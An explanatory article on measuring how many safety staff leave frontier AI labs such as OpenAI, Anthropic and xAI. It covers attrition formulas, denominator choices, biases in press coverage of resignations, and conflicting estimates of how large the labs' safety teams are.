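# Measuring how many safety staff leave frontier AI labs, and whether that is more than normal turnover

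## What is being counted, and how an attrition rate is calculated

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their safety staff are the employees whose main job is to make those models safe. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as their developers intend, or look for ways to keep future systems under human control. Since 2024 the press has reported a long series of departures among safety staff. Every employer loses people, so a list of names is not enough to tell whether more are leaving than expected. That also requires knowing how many people could have left and how many usually do.

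The best-known departures date from May 2024. In July 2023, OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist of OpenAI, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. Both resigned in mid-May, and Leike wrote that safety had given way to "shiny products". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people, within the company. OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the work, according to Quartz. Kahn also counted at least six safety researchers from other teams who had left in recent months. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, asked whether the departures were gradually depleting the company's safety team. Daniel Kokotajlo,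 who had also left, later gave Fortune (2024) his own count of the losses.

Attention rose again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, and a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credited the resignation with propelling AI risk into the public eye. Such public resignations were not uncommon by then, as Fortune (2026) noted, though most of the earlier criticism had been directed at OpenAI. A count of exits is a poor measure of how many staff are worried, because worried staff can stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with part of Coxon's warning while still working there.

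### Exits and internal moves

An exit is any end of employment at a lab, whether by resignation, dismissal or layoff. A move to another team inside the lab is not an exit.

Official labour statistics make nearly the same distinction. The US government's monthly survey of employers, described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, divides "separations" from the payroll into quits, which are voluntary; layoffs and discharges, which are involuntary and include firings for cause; and a remainder for retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to other locations. Transfers within the same location do not count. Because the survey covers single workplaces, a researcher who moved from a company's New York office to its California office would count as a separation in the official figures but not as an exit from the lab. The Bureau's *Job Openings and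 Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* also exclude outside contractors and consultants from a workplace's employment and separations, since their own employers report them. Anyone calculating a lab's attrition rate has to include contractors in both the exits and the headcount, or leave them out of both.

The OpenAI departures of 2024 included all three kinds of move. Kokotajlo quit because he had lost trust in the company's leadership. OpenAI reportedly fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information. The roughly 25 people remaining on the Superalignment team moved to other jobs within OpenAI. An outsider who saw only that a team of about 27 had shrunk to zero in a week might conclude that all of them had left the company, but the only known exits that week were the team's two leaders. If some of the other 25 moved to product work, OpenAI also lost safety staff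 whom an attrition rate would not count, because they stayed at the company.

The "voluntary" label also gives little information about motive. Sutskever resigned voluntarily, but his statement praised the company's leaders, and Hetzner read it as pointing to other, personal interests. An exit is safety-motivated if concern about AI risk, or about the lab's handling of it, was a main reason for leaving. Classifying an exit this way requires evidence about the person that an employment record does not contain.

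### Exits and changes in team size

Headcount is a stock, a number at one moment. Exits and hires are flows, which build up over a period; the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction, and notes that twelve monthly flows add up to a yearly total while twelve monthly stocks do not. Stock and flows fit together like this:

headcount at the end = headcount at the start + hires − exits + moves in from other teams − moves out to other teams

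A hypothetical safety team starts the year with 30 people and loses nine of them, with no internal moves. During the year, the lab either hires nobody for the team or hires 15 people, all of whom stay to the end of the year.

| | No new hires | 15 new hires |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount at the start | 30 | 30 |
| Exits | 9 | 9 |
| Hires | 0 | 15 |
| Headcount at the end | 21 | 36 |
| Net change | −9 | +6 |
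| Average headcount | 25.5 | 33 |
| Exits ÷ average headcount | 35% | 27% |
| Share of the original 30 still there | 70% | 70% |

With the hires, the team grows by a fifth while losing almost a third of the people it began with. A lab could truthfully announce that its safety team was larger than ever even though nine of its original 30 researchers had left. Readers can't work out the number of exits from the growth alone, because a team could grow from 30 to 36 with six hires and no exits, or with 26 hires and 20 exits.

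Hiring also affects measures that look like evidence on retention, such as median tenure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months, which he attributed to rapid hiring. Median tenure can be short without heavy turnover. If a company more than doubles its staff in nine months, its median tenure will be below nine months even if nobody leaves, because over half of its staff joined in that time.

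### From exits to a yearly rate

The attrition rate is the number of exits in a period divided by the number of people who could have left. That second number is the denominator. J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides for US employers, gives the standard version:

yearly attrition rate = exits during the year ÷ average headcount during the year

The simplest average is the midpoint between the opening and closing headcounts, as in the table. Averaging monthly headcounts is better when hiring comes in bursts.

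In fast-growing labs, the choice of denominator can affect the attrition rate more than anything else. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. If a hypothetical 20 people had left Anthropic in that period, its attrition rate would be 24% of the opening headcount, 7% of the closing headcount, or 10% of the average of the two. A critic and a defender of the company could therefore cite very different rates from the same accurate count of exits.

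A second method avoids the moving denominator by following a cohort, a fixed group such as everyone hired in one year. The retention rate is the share of the cohort still employed after a stated time. When Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, reported that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, that was a retention rate. To compare it with a yearly attrition rate one has to convert it. If the same fraction *a* of the remaining group leaves every year, then (1 − *a*) of it survives one year, (1 − *a*)² survives two, and (1 − *a*)^t survives *t* years. Setting that equal to the retention rate *R* and solving for *a* gives

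yearly attrition rate = 1 − R^(1/t)

If 64% of a hypothetical cohort remains after two years, its yearly attrition rate is 1 − √0.64, or 20%. Halving the 36% loss would give 18%, which is too low because fewer people remain to leave in the second year.

The formula also works for periods shorter than a year, with *t* as a fraction. A group that loses 10% of its members in six months has *R* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.5, so its yearly rate is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it loses 10% in three months, the rate is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The conversion assumes that people keep leaving at the same rate, which is a riskier assumption for shorter periods.

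The two methods give different answers even with perfect data. Dividing exits by headcount also counts replacements who leave, so a ten-person team that turns over completely twice in a year has a rate of 200%, while a cohort's rate can't exceed 100%. The gap is small at ordinary rates. If 20% of any cohort leaves each year at a steady pace and the lab fills every vacancy immediately, exits divided by headcount come to about 22%.

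Misreading the official statistics can cause a larger error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates its "annual average rate" by dividing the sum of twelve months' separations by the sum of twelve months' employment, so it is an average *monthly* rate. A published figure of 2% therefore means about 24% a year (2% × 12), or 21% of a fixed cohort leaving within a year. Comparing a lab's yearly attrition with the unconverted 2% would make turnover look unusually high at almost any lab.

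### Four choices behind any rate

Before calculating a rate, one has to decide who is in the group, which exits count, over which period, and compared with whom.

The numerator and denominator of an attrition rate must cover the same people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) places Coxon, the researcher who resigned, on Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the first and largest stage of training a model. By Coxon's own account, safety motivated the resignation, but Coxon was not on the safety staff. Adding Coxon to a count of departing safety researchers while leaving the rest of the pretraining team out of the denominator would inflate the rate. A study of everyone who leaves over safety needs the whole company's staff as its denominator.

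Which exits count depends on the question. Someone studying whether staff are losing confidence might count only resignations, while someone studying how much expertise a lab has lost would include dismissals. The comparison figure has to cover the same kinds of exit, since a rate that includes firings will look high beside one that covers only quits. The count also needs a rule for moves between labs. According to PBS, Coxon did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, and so must have left OpenAI at some point too. That was an exit from OpenAI, but not from frontier labs as a group if Coxon's next job was at Anthropic.

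The period is the easiest of the four to abuse. Two of about 27 people left Superalignment in the week the team ended. The conversion formula, with *t* equal to one fifty-second of a year, turns that into a yearly attrition rate of 98%. The arithmetic is right, but the rate is worthless because the week was chosen for its departures. Any period drawn tightly around a known cluster of exits has the same fault in a milder form. Pay schedules also bunch exits. Coxon told Axios of quitting two months before any of Coxon's Anthropic equity would have vested (become Coxon's to keep). Someone who waits for the vesting date instead moves an exit from one quarter to the next. A full year, fixed in advance, is much harder to distort.

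The last choice is which base rate to compare against, meaning the attrition rate expected among comparable staff when nothing unusual is happening. Multiplying the base rate by headcount gives the expected number of exits. With an invented base rate of 15%, a team of 30 would lose four or five people a year on average. If each person independently has a 15% chance of leaving, seven or more will leave in about one year in seven, and nine or more in about one year in 36. Seven exits would probably make the news, but they would be weak evidence that anything was wrong. Colleagues also don't decide independently. Leike's announcement followed Sutskever's within hours, for example. When people leave together, large clusters occur more often than this calculation predicts, and the reasons can be innocent or alarming.

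### What the labs disclose

No frontier lab publishes attrition by team, so outsiders can't simply look up how many safety staff a lab has or how many have left. The most recent chance to learn more about a lab's workforce was Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the filing on the need to keep "exceptional people". The trade publication Human Resources Director (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks*, reports revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over twelve months and the company's heavy dependence on its founders, senior managers and key technical staff, but gives no attrition rate.

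The same article cites Anthropic research from October 2026 showing that the junior share of employees in technical departments had fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025. The company could have hired fewer junior staff, promoted some, or lost some, and any of these could produce that fall. Like revenue per employee, the figure describes the company as a whole and can't be used to count departures from the safety teams.

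## Press reports and public announcements

The labs don't publish lists of departing staff, so outsiders learn of most departures through the news. Reporters cover a departure when they learn of it from a source or a public announcement and think readers will care. Both conditions depend on who left and how, so the departures that are reported are not a representative sample of all departures.

### How an exit becomes public

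Usually the person leaving announces it in a post on X or LinkedIn, as Jan Leike did when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Some people also go to a newspaper. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. Lambert (2026) reports in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that Coxon arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before posting.

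If someone who leaves a role says nothing, the news has to come from colleagues or the lab. In July 2024, OpenAI told its staff that it had moved Aleksander Mądry out of his job as head of Preparedness, the team that tests models for catastrophic risks. A week later, Palazzolo described the internal announcement in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, published in the technology publication The Information. News of a dismissal can come from the employer. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI commented publicly on firing three employees in October 2026.

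Reporters then ask the lab for comment, and sometimes the answer makes clear what happened. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the seven-person team no longer existed. OpenAI then confirmed to Ropek (2026) that the team's members had moved to other roles, as reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. xAI did not respond to questions about its departures that month. Even a helpful answer usually covers only the person or team the reporter asked about, and the lab need not mention anyone else who left.

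Press reports and public announcements miss some departures at every stage, from the announcement to the news story. People who leave without announcing it are hard to find, and until 2024 OpenAI's non-disparagement terms gave some departing employees a reason to stay silent. A junior researcher may post a goodbye that no reporter sees or no editor wants to run. Internal moves rarely make the news unless they involve a leader or a whole team. The press is much more likely to cover a departure if the person held a leadership role, wrote a dramatic letter, or left within days of someone else.

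Three people who left Anthropic in early 2026 had none of those advantages. VKTR, a trade publication, lists Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher who went to OpenAI as head of Preparedness; Harsh Mehta, who worked in research and development; and Behnam Neyshabur, a senior AI researcher. Mehta and Neyshabur said they were leaving to "start something new". In an early February announcement, Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, in language similar to that of the resignations that made headlines days later. But Scandinaro was joining a competitor, and neither of the two press round-ups discussed below included the move.

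### The week of 9 February 2026

Those round-ups covered a week in which several departures became public. On Monday 9 February, Mrinank Sharma posted a two-page resignation letter on X, warning that "the world is in peril". Tony Wu, a cofounder of xAI, announced his departure the same day. On Tuesday, another xAI cofounder, Jimmy Ba, announced his, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive. Hitzig's essay appeared on Wednesday, and the news about the mission alignment team came out at about the same time.

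| Who | Lab | What happened | Safety staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Resigned; posted on 9 February | Yes, led the safeguards research team |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Resigned; essay on 11 February | Not evidently; a research scientist who objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
| Tony Wu | xAI | Left; posted on 9 February | No, led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | xAI | Left; posted on 10 February | Partly, led research and safety |
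| At least five other xAI staff | xAI | Announced their exits on social media | Unknown |
| Ryan Beiermeister | OpenAI | Fired in early January; reported on 10 February | Yes, by press descriptions |
| Mission alignment team (seven people) | OpenAI | Moved to other teams | Not an exit |

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted "at least four top figures" leaving: Sharma, Hitzig, Wu and Ba. CNN gave no total, but described a "wave" that included those four, Beiermeister, and at least five more xAI staff.

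Even for xAI alone, the outlets' totals differed. CNN's figures add up to at least seven people in a week. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, used employees' public posts to count at least eight researchers, including two cofounders, over "the past few weeks". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk suggests spate of xAI exits have been push, not pull* reported that at least nine engineers, including the two cofounders, had announced their exits in the past week. Some of the nine had left several weeks earlier, according to AIChief's *Controversy Sparks xAI's Senior Engineer & Co-Founder Exodus*, a rewrite of TechCrunch's reporting. All three totals could be right, because the outlets counted different groups (staff, researchers and engineers) over different dates.

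None of these totals is a count of safety staff. Sharma is the only person in the table who clearly did safety work and left that week. Ba also counts if leading both research and safety qualifies as safety work. Beiermeister had left a month earlier. The seven people on the mission alignment team still worked at OpenAI, although the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned in July. Adding Scandinaro, whom the round-ups left out, gives two or three departures from safety jobs across three labs in early February.

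Tech Brew wrote of that week that "key people tasked with keeping AI safe are departing over ethical concerns", and the broadcaster Scripps News ran Barrett (2026), *AI safety shake-up*. Tech Brew's description doesn't fit the xAI cofounders Wu and Ba well. Both posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so they may not have chosen to leave.

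Exits that happen close together attract attention even when the timing is due to chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labs employ 300 safety staff in total and 15% of them leave each year. That is 45 exits a year, or a little under one a week. If people leave independently, two or more will leave in the same week about one week in five, so a reporter could find a "wave" of that size roughly ten times a year. Whether any of these became a story would depend mostly on who the people were and what they wrote when they left.

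Public posts can also miss many departures. By mid-March, Fortune (2026) had reported that nine of xAI's 11 cofounders other than Musk had left since 2024, along with about a dozen senior engineers. The Information later reported, citing several people with knowledge of the moves, that more than 50 researchers and engineers had left since SpaceX acquired xAI in February, not counting the cofounders. Part of the rise from nine to 50 comes from the extra months, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the share of exits that posts reveal. But The Information's figure includes people the company had laid off or fired, who have less reason to write a public farewell. It also covers departures from all work on xAI's Grok models and doesn't separate out safety staff.

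### An inflated job title

Several outlets overstated Sharma's role. NDTV's headline was *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, and Business Today (2026) used the same title. Further down, both articles correctly described him as the head of the safeguards research team. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

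Anthropic had an interest in making the loss look small, but its statement agrees with the body of both outlets' articles, so there is little reason to doubt it. The correction doesn't change a count of departing safety staff, because Sharma belongs in it under either title. But someone counting departures of leaders from headlines would wrongly record that Anthropic had lost the person responsible for all of its safety work, rather than the head of one research team.

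### A job change found weeks later

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Mądry as head of Preparedness. In April 2025, Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become "an intern" on an OpenAI team working on uses of AI in healthcare. His profile now listed him as the former head of Preparedness. A freelance journalist reported on the post the next day in the newsletter Obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told the journalist that Candela was focusing on other areas within the company and would "probably be involved in preparedness in some capacity". OpenAI had also put a safety advisory group led by Sandhini Agarwal in charge of preparedness decisions and divided the rest of the work among several teams.

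Candela was in charge of OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, a closely watched post, but for about three weeks nobody outside the company seems to have reported that he had changed jobs. The story depended on him updating LinkedIn. Reporters would be much less likely to notice the same move by an ordinary member of the team.

OpenAI's Preparedness team lost two heads in about nine months, but neither man left the company. A headline about a safety leader "stepping down" could therefore describe either a resignation or an internal move like Candela's, and readers can find out which only by reading the story or asking the lab.

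### A list of departing leaders

In July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI's head of safety systems, Gizmodo published a timeline to support the impression that a head of safety at OpenAI is "pretty much always leaving". The writer warned that it might be missing some details. It has eight entries:

- Leike, who led Superalignment, left in May 2024.
- The Superalignment team dissolved.
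- Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), left in October 2024.
- Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year later.
- The mission alignment team disbanded in February 2026.
- Achiam, its leader, became "chief futurist".
- Achiam resigned in July 2026.
- Heidecke was leaving.

Five of these entries are exits, two are team closures and one is a change of title, so counting every entry as an exit would overstate the number of exits by 60%.

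The five people also led five different teams or areas of work, each of which lost a leader once in the timeline. The article jokingly compares OpenAI's safety leadership to the drummer's seat in the fictional band Spinal Tap, which one musician after another fills. The job that fits this comparison is head of Preparedness, which changed hands repeatedly but isn't on the list because Mądry and Candela stayed at the company.

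Ilya Sutskever, who led Superalignment with Leike, is also missing, as are two people named in Obsolete: John Schulman, a cofounder who led alignment work and left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, who left that November. Beiermeister would be a fourth. Adding them brings the total from five to nine, and it kept rising. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that Agarwal had left in July and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year.

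Even a complete list of departures wouldn't give a rate, because it would omit the leaders who stayed. "Safety leadership", which Gizmodo acknowledges defining loosely, also has no fixed number of posts. The timeline covers 26 months, from May 2024 to July 2026. To use invented numbers, five safety leaders at any one time would make about 10.8 person-years over that period, and 15 would make 32.5, so the same number of departures from OpenAI would give a rate three times as high with five leaders as with 15.

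| | 5 leaders at a time | 15 leaders at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 exits (Gizmodo's timeline) | 46% a year | 15% a year |
| 9 exits (with the four missing names) | 83% a year | 28% a year |

The same events are therefore consistent with anything from modest turnover to losing nearly all the leaders every year. Turnover among leaders may also be a poor guide to turnover among the researchers under them, who could be leaving faster or slower.

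The list is better evidence of reorganisation. Three of the five people had led groups that OpenAI closed: Leike, Achiam and, according to Obsolete, Brundage. Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over Heidecke's teams, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Gizmodo suggested that these changes could reflect a young industry still working out where safety checks belong, and acknowledged that it had no direct evidence for a worse explanation.

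### Why more coverage need not mean more exits

Press reports are good evidence for individual departures. If a named person has posted a resignation or the lab has confirmed it, the person almost certainly left. Dates need more care, because a story may appear days or weeks after the exit. Beiermeister was dismissed in January, but the first news story appeared in February, and the xAI engineers who posted late could be misdated in the same way. Such errors matter little in a yearly count but can create a false cluster in a weekly one.

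A trend is much harder to get from the news, since

reported exits = actual exits × share of exits that the press reports

and outsiders see only the left-hand side. Say 40 safety staff leave in each half of a year. If the press covers 10% of them in the first half and 25% in the second, the number of reported exits goes from four to ten, although nothing has changed inside the labs.

Some departures get far more attention than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for three resignation posts on X. Leike's drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Sharma's about one million in its first 48 hours, and Coxon's more than 100 million within days. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, gave a later figure of 159 million for Coxon and recalled Sharma's exit as "a minor stir". The ratios are rough because the counts cover different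 lengths of time and are affected by how X ranks posts. Seniority can't explain the gap, because Leike and Sharma both led teams and Coxon did not.

Lichtenberg attributes the reaction partly to the public mood, which had turned against data centres during 2026, and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Lambert points to a run of alarming AI news over the year and calls the resignation itself "fairly innocuous". Newton, a journalist who covers the industry, didn't think much of the post at first. By any of these accounts, the size of the reaction depended heavily on timing, which is unrelated to how many people were leaving.

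Attention to one departure can also carry over to the next. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) appeared in the same week as Coxon's post and covered two people, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, who were moving to independent safety research. The title is accurate if "more" means two additional researchers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the rate of departures was rising. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as "at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement" since 2023, but that total includes an open letter from more than 1,100 employees who had not resigned.

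There is little direct data on the volume of coverage. In *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, Simon searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets through Media Cloud, an open-source media archive, and found that the share of stories mentioning AI stayed near 10% from January 2025 to June 2026. February's cluster of resignations therefore did not coincide with any large, lasting rise in AI coverage as a whole. But that share includes stories on topics such as chip prices and homework, so coverage of safety could have grown a great deal within it. The period also ends before the surge of attention that followed Coxon's resignation in September.

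Nobody appears to have published a similar series for stories about staff leaving AI labs. A monthly series would be fairly easy to produce with Media Cloud, but it would not be enough to correct the press counts. More stories about departures could mean that reporters had become more interested or that more people had left. Telling these apart requires a count of departures that doesn't depend on the news.

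## Insiders' counts and the size of safety teams

People who have worked inside a lab can count departures that never made the news, and they have some idea of how many colleagues stayed. The best-known such count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. That August, he estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, which would mean about 14 departures, or 47% of the group.

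### What Kokotajlo counted

Kokotajlo gave the estimate in an interview with Fortune. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) describes AGI safety as work on techniques to keep a future AGI system from causing a catastrophe or threatening human existence. The group of 30 therefore leaves out staff who worked only on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. Kokotajlo said people left slowly and steadily during 2024, "individually giving up" rather than coordinating.

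Goldman names ten of the people who left: Sutskever, Leike, John Schulman and seven other researchers. *OpenAI Exodus*, a post about the departures known by May 2024, names five more: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov, William Saunders, Ryan Lowe and Kokotajlo himself. That makes 15 names, one more than Kokotajlo's figures imply. Some of the 15 may fall outside his group of 30, but it seems unlikely that he greatly exaggerated the number of exits.

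The size of the group is less certain. When OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, the team had about 25 members besides its two leaders, and Saunders had already left in February. Superalignment therefore had at least 28 people at the start of the year, so a group of 30 that included all of them would have had very few people from other teams, such as Kokotajlo. Either Kokotajlo didn't count everyone on Superalignment or his "about 30" is somewhat low. If the group had 40 people, the same 14 exits would be 35% of it.

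Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI before most of these departures. He knew from his own time there who worked on AGI safety up to April, and his friends still doing that work in August are a likely source for the figure of 16. He could have missed people hired after April, but that doesn't matter if he meant that 16 of the original 30 remained, which is how Goldman's wording reads. If he was instead comparing the group's size at two dates, any new hires among the 16 would mean that more than 14 people had left. An error of up to two in the figure of 16 would put the share of the 30 who had left anywhere from 40% to 53%.

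Kokotajlo told Goldman that after Superalignment closed, some of its remaining members moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. They should be among the 16 who stayed.

Kokotajlo was an open critic of OpenAI. A week before the article appeared, he and Saunders had sent a California state senator a letter accusing the company of arguing in bad faith against an AI safety bill. He had a reason to choose a group in which the losses looked severe, although it was also the group he knew best. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record on "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial, but did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. OpenAI had the records to correct a badly wrong figure, so its failure to do so is mild evidence that this one was roughly right, though companies often avoid discussing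 staffing at all.

### How "nearly half" became "more than half"

Goldman wrote in Fortune that "nearly half" of the AGI safety staff had left, a fair description of 14 out of 30. Other outlets changed the fraction, the group or both. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* and Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* rounded the figure to half and applied it to safety staff in general. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI researcher claims the ChatGPT maker could be on the precipice of AGI* applied it to the Superalignment team. In October 2024, Obsolete's *End of an Era* named the correct group but attributed "more than half" to Fortune.

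| Outlet | Share reported to have left | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman | Nearly half | Staff focused on the long-term risks of AI |
| The Decoder | About half | AGI safety researchers, then "the company's safety researchers" |
| Tech.co | Half in the headline, almost half below it | The safety team |
| Windows Central | Almost half, then more than half | The Superalignment team |
| Obsolete | More than half | Employees focused on AGI safety |

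Obsolete's error is small, because "more than half" of 30 means at least 16 exits instead of 14, which is within the uncertainty of Kokotajlo's estimate. Misstating which group he was counting causes a much larger error. In November 2024, AI News put OpenAI's safety team at over 80 people, so a reader who took "half of OpenAI's safety team" literally would infer about 40 exits. Windows Central's version can't be right, since OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team three months earlier. The same article misdates Kokotajlo's departure to early 2023, more than a year too early, which would put him outside the company for the whole period he was describing.

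### How many safety staff there are

The figure of over 80 is the size of the group that Lilian Weng had built since 2023 and was then leaving. AI News describes its members as scientists, researchers and policy experts. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on OpenAI's board, gave a larger number in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI. He said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a repost of live trial coverage.

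Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson had tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI that March. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, the count was roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Mentat adds that the column doesn't define a safety role or disclose how Olson counted, so outsiders can't check the total or repeat the count a year later.

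Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together. Kolter's matching number supports the OpenAI figure, though both may have come from OpenAI. Because the teams differ so much in size, a combined attrition rate for all four labs would mostly reflect OpenAI. If xAI lost its entire safety team, the combined rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

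Olson's 3.4% is a share of the workforce, so it can fall even if nobody leaves. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post prompted by the column, put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,500 and its target for the end of 2026 at 8,000. If the company met that target and kept the same 200 safety staff, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. A falling share could show that a lab was spending its money on other work, but it is not evidence that safety staff were leaving.

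Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the AI safety field since 2022, arrived at much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety worldwide, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The technical total includes 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic and five at Meta. The governance total includes another ten each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and nobody at Anthropic.

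Readers questioned the figures for the labs almost at once. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that the estimates covered teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. McAleese had looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published research, and then made "an intuitive guess" at its size. McAleese accepted that the numbers for the two labs could be too low, because both had grown quickly.

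Another reader noted that McAleese had revised the figures for earlier years only upwards, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a simpler model. One research group, Apart Research, was also listed twice, with ten people and with 40, a mistake that emerged in the comments. McAleese later replaced both entries with a single entry of 30, which removed 20 people from the count, more than the technical estimate for all of OpenAI.

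McAleese's estimates are also unsuitable for studying attrition, because the model applies each organisation's present size to every year since its founding. It gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in both 2010 and 2025. It gives OpenAI 15 throughout 2024, when the company's Superalignment team alone had nearly twice as many, so that year's departures do not appear in the series. McAleese wanted to measure the growth of the whole field, for which errors at one lab matter less.

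| Count for OpenAI | Date | Group | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Early 2024 | Working on AGI safety | About 30 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2024 | Those of the 30 who remained | About 16 |
| AI News | November 2024 | Safety team built by Weng | Over 80 |
| McAleese | 2025 | Technical safety, full-time equivalents | 15 |
| McAleese | 2025 | Governance, full-time equivalents | 10 |
| Kolter | May 2026 | All safety groups | About 200 |

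The table's counts of OpenAI's safety staff rise fivefold in three months, fall by more than two-thirds, then rise eightfold. Most of these jumps come from changes in who was being counted, although OpenAI probably did hire safety staff between 2024 and 2026. The counts also differ much more for OpenAI than for the other labs. Olson's total for the four labs is 268 higher than McAleese's, and OpenAI accounts for about 175 of that difference.

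### Who counts as safety staff

Kolter's description of OpenAI's safety work helps explain the gap. He listed a safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations; a preparedness team; an alignment team, which helps train models to follow human values; a model policy team, which writes the specification for how models should behave; and other teams that carry out investigations. Kokotajlo would presumably have counted much of the alignment team and perhaps some of the preparedness team. He would have left out someone who builds filters to stop ChatGPT helping with fraud, although that person's main job is plainly to make an AI system safer.

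Work on future systems is also hard to separate from work on present ones in practice. Goldman notes that researchers working on AGI safety developed some of the best methods for controlling today's models, including ones that stop the models from writing malware or giving instructions for making bioweapons. A researcher could do the same work under either label, depending on which team had an opening.

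It is also unclear whether to count policy staff. The list in *OpenAI Exodus* leaves out Cullen O'Keefe, who had recently left OpenAI, because O'Keefe worked on policy and legal questions and was "not a clear cut case of working on safety". But it includes Kokotajlo, whom Fortune described as a governance researcher. Both decisions are defensible, but adding one person to a list of seven raises the number of exits by 14%.

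McAleese acknowledged that a lab could have many people who work on safety some of the time, and that the estimates would miss their contribution. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that the figures counted people working at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Some researchers work almost entirely on safety but never call their work that.

Full-time equivalents are a reasonable measure of effort, but the denominator of an attrition rate should be a headcount. Suppose 20 researchers each spend half their time on safety and three of them leave. The attrition rate is three out of 20, or 15%. Dividing the three exits by ten full-time equivalents would give 30%, because each person who leaves would count as one and each person on the team as half.

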